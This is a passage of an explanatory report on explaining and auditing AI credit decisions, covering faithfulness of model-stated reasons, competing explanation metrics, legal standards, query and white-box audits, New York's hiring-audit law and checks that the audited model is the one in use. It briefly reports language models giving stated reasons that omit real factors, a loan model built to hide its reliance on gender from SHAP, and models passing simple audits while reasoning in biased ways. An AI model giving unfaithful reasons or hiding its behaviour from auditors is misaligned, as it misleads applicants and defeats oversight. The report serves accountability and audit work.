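Neither standard expressly requires a lender to test the reason a model gives, and an untested reason may be true. But if an applicant challenges the refusal, the lender's only evidence for an untested reason would be text from the model whose decision is in dispute. That text is weak support for a legal notice, because in experiments stated reasons often omit a factor that influenced the model's output.

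*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that American adverse action notices must also be faithful because part of their purpose is to prevent discrimination. A notice that cites an applicant's debt ratio when their religion changed the outcome would defeat that purpose, even if the debt ratio is correct.

The position is less clear if a loan officer reads the model's reasons and then decides. A reason that persuades the officer becomes part of the actual basis for the refusal, even if it did not affect the model's recommendation, and the lender can truthfully report it as the officer's reason. But if the officer just follows the recommendation, the refusal still depends on whatever influenced the model.

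A true explanation may also be incomplete. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) had 20 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, explain refusals under fixed rules. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which disqualified them. Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets, so if the family had reduced them and reapplied, they would have been refused again.

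The five most advanced models cited enough facts to make approval possible in 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons. Performance was worse for refusals with four or more independent reasons, and six of nine tests of advanced or reasoning models fell below 80%. Asking for every applicable rule helped the weaker models and would also suit Regulation B, which doesn't let a lender leave out a principal reason.

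Arunkumar recommends building explanations of eligibility decisions from the rules that produced them. A lender could do this by using the language model only to extract facts from documents and a scorecard to make the decision. If the language model makes the decision, there is no written rule to consult, so the lender has to test the reasons the model gives.

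## Do computed explanations meet the legal standard?

Explanations computed with SHAP, LIME or a counterfactual search only partly meet the legal standard. They can help an applicant spot wrong data, but they usually can't show that a refusal was wrong. Researchers also disagree about how to measure the explanations' accuracy, and legal experts have found them hard to follow.

Between them, the legal texts set three tests for an explanation. It must be accurate about the individual decision, since the CJEU and Regulation B both require the factors that actually led to that decision. It must be intelligible, as the Consumer Credit Directive and Article 86 of the AI Act also require. Finally, the person must be able to use it to challenge the decision, as the CJEU held in the Dun & Bradstreet case. Regulation B has less to do with challenges, although American notices are partly meant to help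 people correct errors.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Edwards and Veale (2017) with the point that an accurate attribution isn't a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object.

### Three measures of accuracy

Researchers check whether an explanation is accurate by changing the input, running the model again and comparing the result with what the explanation implied. There are many ways to do this, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, shows that three well-known measures can contradict each other.

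Suppose a model takes 40 points off an applicant's score for low income and a single deduction of 60 points for high debt, missed payments or both. An applicant with all three problems loses 100 points. The lender can remove a problem from the calculation by replacing that input with a typical value.

Sufficiency tests whether the stated reasons are enough to produce the result. The lender keeps only those problems, removes the others, and sees how far the lost points fall short of 100. Comprehensiveness tests how much the result depends on the stated reasons. The lender removes those problems, keeps the others, and sees how many points the applicant gets back. If s is the number of points lost, the formulas are:

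Sufficiency = s(all problems) − s(only the stated reasons)

Comprehensiveness = s(all problems) − s(all except the stated reasons)

| Reason given | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 100 − 60 = 40 | 100 − 100 = 0 |
| Low income | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 60 = 40 |

"Missed payments" is the better explanation when measured by sufficiency, but "low income" is better when measured by comprehensiveness. Removing the missed payments changes nothing, because the high debt triggers the same deduction.

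Infidelity, a measure for attributions, is the average of (predicted change − actual change)² over a set of test changes, so lower is better. If the lender removes one problem at a time, the applicant gets back 40 points for income and nothing for debt or missed payments. An attribution of 40, 0 and 0 therefore has an infidelity of 0 over these three changes. The Shapley values are 40, 30 and 30, so their infidelity is (0² + 30² + 30²) / 3 = 600.

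But if the lender removes two problems at a time, the first explanation has an infidelity of 1,200, while the Shapley values still have 600. So the same measure can rank two explanations in either order, depending on which changes the lender tests. A lender that used the first explanation, which did perfectly on the first test, would also tell the applicant that debt and missed payments made no difference, although together they lowered the score by 60 points.

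Shanklin and colleagues prove the general point with an invented model that has four inputs. Each of three explanations of the same output comes out best on a different measure:

| Inputs given as the main reasons | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

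They argue that none of the measures is simply wrong, because "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation means. "Missed payments" could mean that the applicant would have got the loan without them, or that they were enough on their own for a refusal. In the example above, if losing 50 points leads to a refusal, the second claim is true and the first is false. A lender should therefore decide what its stated reasons mean before choosing a measure.

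### How a US bank proposed to choose reasons

The same paper examines a procedure for selecting the reasons in adverse action notices. Researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, proposed it in 2022, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure combines related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference case, calculates a Shapley value for each factor and lists the factors with the largest values.

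Shanklin and colleagues support using an approved applicant for the comparison, preferably one close to the cut-off. This is possible under the procedure, but the bank's researchers illustrated the procedure with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every input.

The treatment of combined effects is harder to defend. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit raise an applicant's measured risk by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

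| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk if the lender corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, even though correcting either of the other factors would reduce the risk more. If the lender had recorded credit use incorrectly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

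Ranking factors by the last column wouldn't always work either, because it would overlook two problems that trigger the same deduction, like the high debt and missed payments above. The paper leaves open which rule is right, and so does Regulation B, which requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons but doesn't specify how to divide a combined effect. Listing four reasons would avoid the problem here, but not for a model with dozens of factors.

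### Popular methods disagree with each other

Lenders also have to choose a method, and that choice can change the explanation. LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals gave different explanations for the refused loan. Krishna and colleagues (2024) called such conflicts "the disagreement problem".

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) cite that work in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* as part of the evidence that different methods tend to give widely different results. They argue that an explanation of one case can't reliably describe an arbitrarily complex model, so the methods aren't at fault.

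The argument starts from what someone knows after a refusal, which many possible models could have produced. In this argument, an explanation is "informative" if it excludes enough of those models to narrow down how the real one treats other applications.

Common explanations are provably uninformative if the model can be arbitrarily complex. This holds for counterfactuals for smooth functions and SHAP for decision trees of any depth, and a finite number of extra explanations doesn't help. The same explanations become informative if the recipient also knows that the model is simple enough, for example that its decision trees have only a few levels or that small changes in the data can't move the score sharply.

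Suppose an applicant learns that an income of 70,000 would have led to approval. Without knowing more about the model, they can't conclude that 71,000 would too. They could if the vendor guaranteed that a higher income never lowers the score. Lenders therefore have a reason to ask vendors for such guarantees and to pass them on with the explanation.

### Ten methods scored against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues compared ten explanation methods with the AI Act's requirements. They chose methods that appeared in at least 10 of 30 surveys of the field and rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties. A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each provision requires.

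In their reading, an Article 86 explanation must include only the inputs that mattered, miss none of them, remain stable and be short. They treated resistance to manipulation as partly required. Their formula averages accuracy, robustness and brevity into a score from 0 to 1. Applied to their ratings, it gives these results for four of the methods:

| Method | Accuracy | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
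|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Anchors looks for a short rule, such as "two or more missed payments", that almost always leads to the same decision in similar cases. SHAP also ranked first for the instructions that vendors must give deployers (0.84) and for the technical documentation (0.76).

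These numbers look more precise than they are. ChatGPT produced the first ratings, but the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature, so the final figures are their own judgements. They found that moderate changes to the legal weights didn't alter the ranking, but they didn't vary the ratings themselves. They also warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance.

SHAP's perfect score for accuracy is based on exact values, which are often impractical for lenders to calculate. It also scored 4 out of 5 for resistance to manipulation, although Rawal's team built a loan model and hid its reliance on gender from SHAP.

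Averaging the scores is also a problem because a high score on one property can offset a low score on another. Anchors came second despite poor robustness because its explanations are so short, but a court is unlikely to accept an unreliable explanation just because it is brief. None of the seven properties measures whether a person could use the explanation to contest a decision.

### What legal experts found wanting

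In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed computed explanations to GDPR experts. They contacted about thirty people, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews of about half an hour each.

The experts answered the questionnaire in the role of a bank's in-house legal adviser. A model trained on German credit data had refused a customer, and the experts had to judge explanations meant for an average bank customer. Each expert saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual decision. One of the three, LORE, gives the rule behind the refusal and a rule that would have led to approval.

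| Explanation | Experts who assessed it | Main reactions |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart of the whole model | 9 | Lacked information about the customer's own case; unsuitable for contesting the decision |
| SHAP chart of this decision | 8 | Gave some idea of where to ask questions, but the chart was confusing |
| Counterfactuals from DiCE | 6 | A small majority thought they would help someone contest the decision, but not check whether it was lawful and fair |
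| LORE rules | 4 | Opinions on clarity varied; too little about the reasons for the decision |

Overall, the experts found the explanations incomplete and difficult to understand. One said they would need extra training to interpret the SHAP chart of the whole model. The experts' answers hardly changed when the model had refused a customer by mistake. State and colleagues couldn't say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR.

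The study is too small to rank the methods. No bank customers took part, so the experts had to guess what an average customer would understand. Still, if specialists struggled with these charts, many applicants probably would too.

A lender can fix some of these problems by presenting the results better. In the interviews, the experts generally preferred text combined with a chart, and one suggested a short explanation with further detail on request. The lender could rewrite a SHAP result as "your three missed payments lowered your score the most". But two experts also wanted a justification, which neither SHAP nor a counterfactual provides.

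### Showing that a refusal was wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse. A loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts the refusal and asks what to change, while one who contests it believes the lender made a mistake. They argue that LIME, counterfactuals and Anchors are of little use for showing such a mistake.

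Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's score. This seems absurd, so the model is probably wrong somewhere. But the error could be in how it scores people who ask for larger loans, and this applicant's score could still be correct.

Counterfactuals have a similar weakness. If the model refuses one person but would approve someone almost identical, the approval could be the mistake. Most models make some errors, so a lender could admit that its model has a flaw and still defend the refusal.

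Freiesleben and colleagues identify stronger evidence, which should persuade a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards:

- **Wrong data.** If the lender counted three missed payments instead of one, and the model approves the corrected application, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model.
- **Facts the model didn't consider.** An applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month.
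- **Disagreement between equally good models.** Training involves arbitrary choices, so the same data and procedure can produce many models of similar accuracy. If 60 out of 100 such models would refuse the applicant and 40 would approve them, at least 40 are wrong about this person, whichever answer is correct. The lender would need a good reason to trust the one it happened to use.

A lender with black-box access can test corrected data, but it can't compare equally good models unless the vendor trains them.

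*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) also warns that a counterfactual is unlikely to give someone enough information to contest a decision in court. But neither paper shows that counterfactuals are legally inadequate, because a person can begin a challenge before they have proof that the decision was wrong.

### Explanation or justification?

Górski calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" and thinks lenders should justify their decisions instead. He distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from how they defend it. Judges, for example, state the facts, cite the law and explain how the two lead to the outcome, but nobody expects them to describe their brain activity.

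He also compares a credit score bought from a vendor to expert evidence. A Polish court that relies on an expert must still give its own reasons and can't report only that the expert decided the case. By the same logic, a lender shouldn't just pass on the vendor's score.

To justify refusing the loan, the lender might say that the applicant missed three payments in two years, that borrowers with such records default more often, that it has a legal duty to assess whether people can repay, and that nothing else in the application outweighed the missed payments. The applicant could dispute each of these steps but would find little to dispute in an attribution of "−55 points".

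Other legal researchers share some of his doubts. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that rights to an explanation are reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning don't match. *Lost in Translation* (2024) calls explainable AI an insufficient and even risky tool and urges regulators to reconsider it.

Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues tried to connect the two fields in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024) by examining what European law requires of explanations. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a 2026 review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research attempting to connect them fails.

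A justification can't replace an accurate explanation, though, because a lender could write a persuasive account of the missed payments when the model had lowered the applicant's score for another reason. The danger is greater if a language model writes the text, an approach Górski is exploring. He acknowledges that language models can present false information as fact, and proposes adding rules written by experts.

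The lender therefore needs to establish the real reason for a refusal before it tries to justify refusing someone for that reason. It may find that it can't.

### When the lender and the applicant want different things

Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations fail when the people giving and receiving them have conflicting interests. A lender may prefer a reason that the applicant won't dispute. Explanations depend on the method, its settings and the reference case, so the lender can often choose from several that are all technically correct.

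In the earlier loan example, a lender that didn't want to reopen its payment records could choose the comparison that makes income the main reason. The applicant couldn't know that another comparison would have pointed to a record they could challenge.

Günther and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2022 paper, add that a company can develop a model so that it always comes with harmless-looking explanations. They also cite research showing that explanations are hard to audit afterwards.

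The experts in the GDPR study mostly saw no conflict of interest between the bank and its customer. But State and colleagues had designed the scenario on the assumption that the bank's explanations were truthful, and Bordt and colleagues think the applicant can't take that for granted.

The objection is most convincing when the lender alone chooses the explanation and nobody tests it. It is weaker if the lender chose the method and reference case before seeing any results and others can repeat the calculation.

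### What an imperfect reason is good for

Even an imperfect explanation can help an applicant find a mistake. Someone who learns that the lender counted too many missed payments will object, whether those payments lowered the score by 55 points or 60. One expert in the GDPR study said that counterfactuals let customers check whether the bank had entered their data correctly. Another said that customers could contest an individual decision even without understanding the SHAP chart that explained it.

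*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) similarly says that explanations that only approximate a model have some value, but that people should also learn about their limits, including which cases the explanations cover.

There is little evidence on how well computed explanations work for real applicants. State and colleagues cite two surveys of the research, which found that only about a fifth of explanation methods had been tested with people. Such tests often measure trust or understanding, so they don't necessarily show whether people can find errors in their own data.

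The recorded data may also be more useful here than the explanation. An applicant who sees all three values the lender used can spot a wrong one without an attribution. If the lender used 200 values, an attribution could help the applicant decide which to check first, but it could also lead them to the wrong entries, as in the example of the misrecorded credit use.

If correcting an error leads the model to approve the loan, the applicant has a much stronger case than any attribution could give them. Lenders should therefore include the recorded values with their reasons, even where the law requires only the reasons, as Regulation B does.

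## What can an auditor establish about a closed model?

An auditor who can only send queries to a vendor's model can measure whether it approves some groups more often than others. To find out why, or to rule out faults that nobody has tested for, the auditor usually needs records, training information or the model itself. The findings apply to a refused applicant only if the auditor examined the same model that scored the application.

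| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | What the vendor claims, whether its figures add up and what it left out | Whether the claims are true |
| Queries | How the model treats the cases the auditor submits | How it treats other cases, and often why |
| Queries, logs and training information | How the model treated real applicants, and which of the vendor's choices may have caused a problem | How a complex model calculates its results |
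| White-box access | What the model calculates, as far as the auditor can interpret it | What the lender did with the score |

### Published documents

An auditor can make some checks without the vendor's cooperation. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined the bias audits that a New York City law requires employers to publish for hiring software. In some tables, the stated selection rate didn't equal the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. One report relied entirely on artificial data, yet its dashboard marked every result in green.

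Checks like these expose careless reports, but they can't show that a consistent report is true. A company's internal audits may contain more detail, but Verma and colleagues say the results rarely reach outsiders, who tend not to see such audits as independent.

### A query audit, step by step

To test whether the vendor's model, combined with the lender's cut-off, approves men more often than women, an auditor can submit past applications from both groups to the model and count the approvals in each.

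The number of applications needed depends on the smallest gap the auditor wants to detect, which in this example is 50% against 40%. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap when there is none (95% confidence) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size (80% power). A standard formula gives the number of applications per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

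Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for the chosen confidence and power. The calculation is

n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385

The auditor therefore needs about 385 men and 385 women. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number, so detecting a difference between 50% and 45% takes about 1,560 people per group. If a minority makes up 2% of applicants, the auditor has to collect about 19,250 applications to find 385 from that minority.

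Suppose the model approves 193 of the men and 154 of the women. If the true approval rates were equal, a gap this large would occur about once in 200 such audits. The auditor can report strong evidence that the model approves men more often among applicants like these. The size of the gap is less certain, because the data are compatible with gaps from about 3 to 17 percentage points.

A smaller audit could easily miss the problem. With 100 people in each group, it would detect a true gap of 50% against 40% only about 30% of the time. Observed rates of 50% and 40% would be consistent with no gap or with a gap of more than 20 points.

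How an auditor should interpret such a result depends on whether the vendor has to prove compliance. If the vendor is presumed compliant, the audit has found no significant difference, but if the vendor has to show that any gap is small, it has failed to do so. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares this choice to the burden of proof in law, and also points out that New York's rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant" without specifying what that means.

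Testing many groups creates the opposite risk. An auditor who makes ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even if the model treats everyone equally.

### What the gap doesn't explain

The audit shows unequal outcomes, but several different models could have produced them. Suppose the vendor's model approves 70% of people with higher incomes and 30% of people with lower incomes, whatever their sex:

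| | Approval rate | Share of the men | Share of the women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 70% | 50% | 25% |
| Lower income | 30% | 50% | 75% |

The model then approves 50% of the men and 40% of the women overall, although it treats men and women with similar incomes alike. A model that deducted points for being a woman could produce the same approval rates.

More queries can help separate these explanations. The auditor can compare men and women within each income band, or submit each application twice, changing only the recorded sex. If that change never affects the result, the model probably doesn't use recorded sex directly. It could still rely on a proxy for sex, such as a career break.

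Even if income accounts for the whole gap, the model may still give income too much weight. To judge this, the auditor needs to know how well income predicts repayment, which requires repayment records as well as scores.

### Are queries enough?

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits," by Casper and colleagues, makes the main case that querying a model isn't enough to audit it rigorously. A system can accept far more inputs than anyone could test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and may miss unusual failures. They can show that a fault exists with a finite number of queries, but can't rule out faults without further assumptions.

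They also argue that queries can mislead an auditor, because a model may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. An auditor who sees only the final output also can't examine the parts of a system separately. In the loan example, the auditor couldn't tell whether a low score came from the credit model or from the language model that read the bank statement.

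*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should have at least query access, mainly because queries test the finished model, whereas the same training data or code can produce many models that behave differently. It compares a query audit to crash-testing a car. The vendor doesn't have to reveal its trade secrets, and the auditor can reuse the same test on other vendors' models, try situations that haven't arisen yet and repeat the test cheaply.

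In 2021, while lobbying on the AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* accepts that queries can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that auditors often need more information. But its case for queries is strong for many legal questions about outcomes. If the legal question is whether a lender approves women less often, approval rates are direct evidence, and a court can see the gap without access to the model's weights.

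The objection about the number of possible inputs is also weaker for a credit model with a dozen inputs than for a language model that reads any text, especially if the vendor guarantees that a higher income never lowers the score.

Queries are least useful when the legal question is intent, as it now is under Regulation B for factors that stand in for a protected characteristic. An auditor could use queries to find a pattern in the model's decisions, but not to establish the purpose behind it.

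### Adding logs and training information

Logs show what happened to real applicants, which may differ from what the model does in a test. Suppose the model recommends approval equally often for men and women, but loan officers overrule it more often when the applicant is a woman. An auditor who only queried the vendor's model would find nothing wrong, but could find the problem in the lender's logs if they recorded the score, the recommendation and the final decision.

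An auditor can use the training data to find which groups include few past borrowers, then test more applications from them. Casper and colleagues add that the vendor's own test results help auditors concentrate on what the vendor hasn't checked. If people labelled the training data, it also helps to know who they were, since an unrepresentative group may have passed on its biases.

The training procedure includes the goal the vendor set for the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives the example of Facebook, whose ranking system in about 2017 gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". This amplified emotional content, and posts that drew angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who saw the weighting earlier could have asked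 the company to justify it. In lending, an auditor might find that the vendor trained its model to predict profit instead of repayment, which would raise different questions about its refusals.

A diagram of how the system's parts fit together also helps, because the auditor can then ask to test the language model and the credit model separately.

An auditor can use information about a model's training to form a suspicion, but has to query the finished model to confirm it.

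### White-box access

With white-box access, an auditor can read a whole scorecard and see whether any points depend on sex or postcode. A large neural network is much harder to interpret, but the auditor can still use its weights for some tests, for example by computing gradients to search for inputs that cause failures far more efficiently than by trial and error.

Casper and colleagues also describe a test of whether a language model adjusts its answers to a user's political views. An auditor who can only query the model has to collect examples and look for a difference. White-box access lets the auditor train a second program to guess the user's views from the model's internal values. If the program can't, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to those views than finding no difference in the examples.

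An auditor could use the same approach to see whether a credit model's internal values reveal an applicant's sex. A positive result would be harder to interpret than a negative one, because the information might be present without affecting the score. To find out whether it does, the auditor would have to alter those internal values and see whether the score changed.

Vendors worry that auditors with this much access could leak the model. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run tests remotely without copying the weights, or work at the vendor's premises under confidentiality agreements. They point to nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit sites in person. Remote access that is both flexible and secure was still a research problem when they wrote.

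More access doesn't necessarily produce a better audit report. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a language model write 600 reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. Only the supporting evidence changed between reports on the same passage. Some reports had notes on the passage, some had data from inside a second language model that had processed the passage, and some had both. As a check, another set used internal data from the wrong passage.

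Reviewers scored four of the ten types of report from 1 to 5:

| Evidence supplied | Citations per report | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 3.87 | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal data | 10.13 | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | – | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Internal data more than doubled the number of citations, but the reports tied their claims to the passage less well. The 60 reports with the wrong internal data still cited 9.65 items on average. Of these, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse of evidence, and only three of those warned that their evidence was weak. A reader could easily have thought these reports were well supported.

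The experiment used two small models, and its reports interpreted policy texts, so it is weak evidence about whether an expert with white-box access could find a fault in a credit model. It is more useful as a warning to people who commission audits that a long list of technical evidence does not indicate quality unless someone checks that each item supports the finding it accompanies.

### New York's bias audits

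The most extensive experience with mandatory audits of commercial AI tools comes from New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates.

The audits report an "impact ratio", which divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

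For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the audits of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The others may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgement or carry more weight than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do this, and some may not have used such a tool. An outsider can't tell these employers apart from those that ignored the law.

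Almost all the ratios in the published audits exceeded 0.8. This may reflect which employers published more than how fair the tools are, since an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it or to withhold the audit.

The city's enforcement was also weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

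The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that its commissioner can issue subpoenas. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. Unlike the student investigators, a regulator with these resources could ask an employer why it hadn't published an audit.

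### When the audit covers somebody else's applicants

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits from 44 published reports and found a more basic weakness. Local Law 144 lets auditors pool data from several of a vendor's clients, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

Pooling can hide a serious problem at one client. Suppose two employers use the same tool:

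| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Small employer | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.40 |
| Pooled | 550 of 1,100 (50%) | 520 of 1,100 (47%) | 0.95 |

Both employers could publish the pooled ratio of 0.95, although the small one selects women less than half as often as men. In practice, reports on HireVue's hiring tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to contain results from the same analyses. The law may well allow this, but readers couldn't tell how much of the data came from each company.

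A vendor's single audit of its credit model may not apply to every lender, because lenders have different customers and cut-offs, and a model can treat two groups equally at one cut-off but not at another. For tools that score job candidates, New York's audits compare the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top tenth learns little from that figure. A lender should therefore ask for results on its own applicants at its own cut-off.

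Missing data are another problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has a known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants have no recorded group, the true selection rate lies between

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women, the true selection rate for women could be anywhere from 27% to 60%. The impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, although the published figure would be 0.8.

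On this assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. If they resembled the applicants whose group was known, the share would fall to 28%. Auditors have run into similar difficulties. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of the audit firm Eticas.ai name data reliability and demographic coverage among the problems they met.

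Some auditors used artificial applicants instead, which the law allows if there isn't enough real data. In some of these audits, a random number generator produced the scores, so the results provide no information about the tool.

Most of these audits analysed records of past use, so their failures don't show that query audits can't work. The law doesn't require vendors to give auditors access, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither employers nor their auditors typically have access to the vendor's system or training data. An auditor who could query the tool could submit realistic test applications from groups with too few applicants in the records.

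### What EU authorities can demand

Public authorities in the EU have stronger powers than a private auditor. Article 74 of the AI Act gives market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act's rules on products, full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data the vendor used to train, validate and test it. The vendor may have to provide this access remotely through a software interface. When a bank uses the system to provide financial services, the bank's supervisor is normally the market surveillance authority.

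The authority can get the source code only by making a reasoned request. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and it must have already exhausted the tests and checks it can carry out with the data and documents, or found them insufficient.

Article 74 doesn't mention model weights, so a vendor might argue that they aren't source code. This would matter a lot for a neural network, because the code may only describe how to run it, while the weights contain what it has learned.

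Article 77 also allows public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, to ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests if the documents aren't enough to establish whether a system has violated someone's rights. An equality body that suspected a credit model of discriminating against women could therefore get a query audit without the vendor's consent.

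These powers may be of limited use for now. Article 74 already applies, but vendors don't have to produce the technical documentation until December 2027. The applicant and the lender also don't get access themselves, because authorities must keep trade secrets confidential.

### Is the audited model the one that decides?

Query results are guaranteed to show how a system behaves in practice only if the auditor and the lender's customers get the same model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* presents the results as a guaranteed guide, but vendors can change a model under the same name, as Facchini found. Explanations and audit responses can also be made to mislead, so an auditor should compare them with real decisions.

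The simplest protection is for the vendor to give the audited model an exact version number and keep the model unchanged, while the lender logs that number with each decision. This makes a change easier to notice but still relies on the vendor to report the version correctly.

An auditor can use repeat queries to check whether the audited version of a model is the one that made past decisions. For a conventional credit model, the auditor can take past decisions from the lender's own logs, submit the same inputs to the audited version and compare the scores, which should match exactly. If 5% of the decisions came from a different model and would now get a different score, a random sample of 59 decisions would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

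A language model's answers to the same question can vary, so one mismatch proves little and the auditor has to compare many answers. Suppose the audited model classified an unclear payment as a loan repayment in 60 of 100 attempts, and the model now in use does so in 42 of 100. If the model had not changed, a difference this large would occur about 1% of the time.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) extended this idea to whole texts by testing whether answers from two sources could come from the same model. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed significantly from those of the original models. A company may compress a model to save money or add a hidden watermark to its text, so a difference isn't necessarily a sign of deception or even a fault. But an audit of the original model wouldn't automatically apply to the altered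 version.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to eight model configurations from three unofficial resellers of well-known models. One reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" differed significantly from OpenAI's versions on mathematics and science questions. A second method, which identifies models by characteristic patterns in their answers, broadly supported the findings. A vendor that buys a language model through such a reseller could unknowingly pass on the wrong model to a lender.

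A model that passes the test may still be a different one. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that the test covers only the questions in the sample, so two models could agree on mathematics but not on bank statements. In the loan example, the auditor should test with realistic bank statements.

The test also needs reference scores. Anyone can download a Llama model and run it to get reference outputs, but the vendor's closed credit model has no public copy. The auditor should therefore save a set of test applications and their scores during the audit, so that the lender can resubmit the applications every month and compare the scores.

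### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography could provide stronger evidence without revealing the model. During the audit, the vendor publishes a short code, called a commitment, calculated from the model's weights. If the vendor later changes the weights, they will no longer match the code. However, the code alone doesn't show which model produced a particular score.

A zero-knowledge proof can close that gap. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, describe how to build such proofs into audits. For a credit score, the vendor would prove that

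C(x, w) = y

Here x is the application, w the secret weights, y the score and C the model's calculation. If the proof also shows that w matches the published commitment, the lender can verify, without seeing the weights, that the audited model produced this score.

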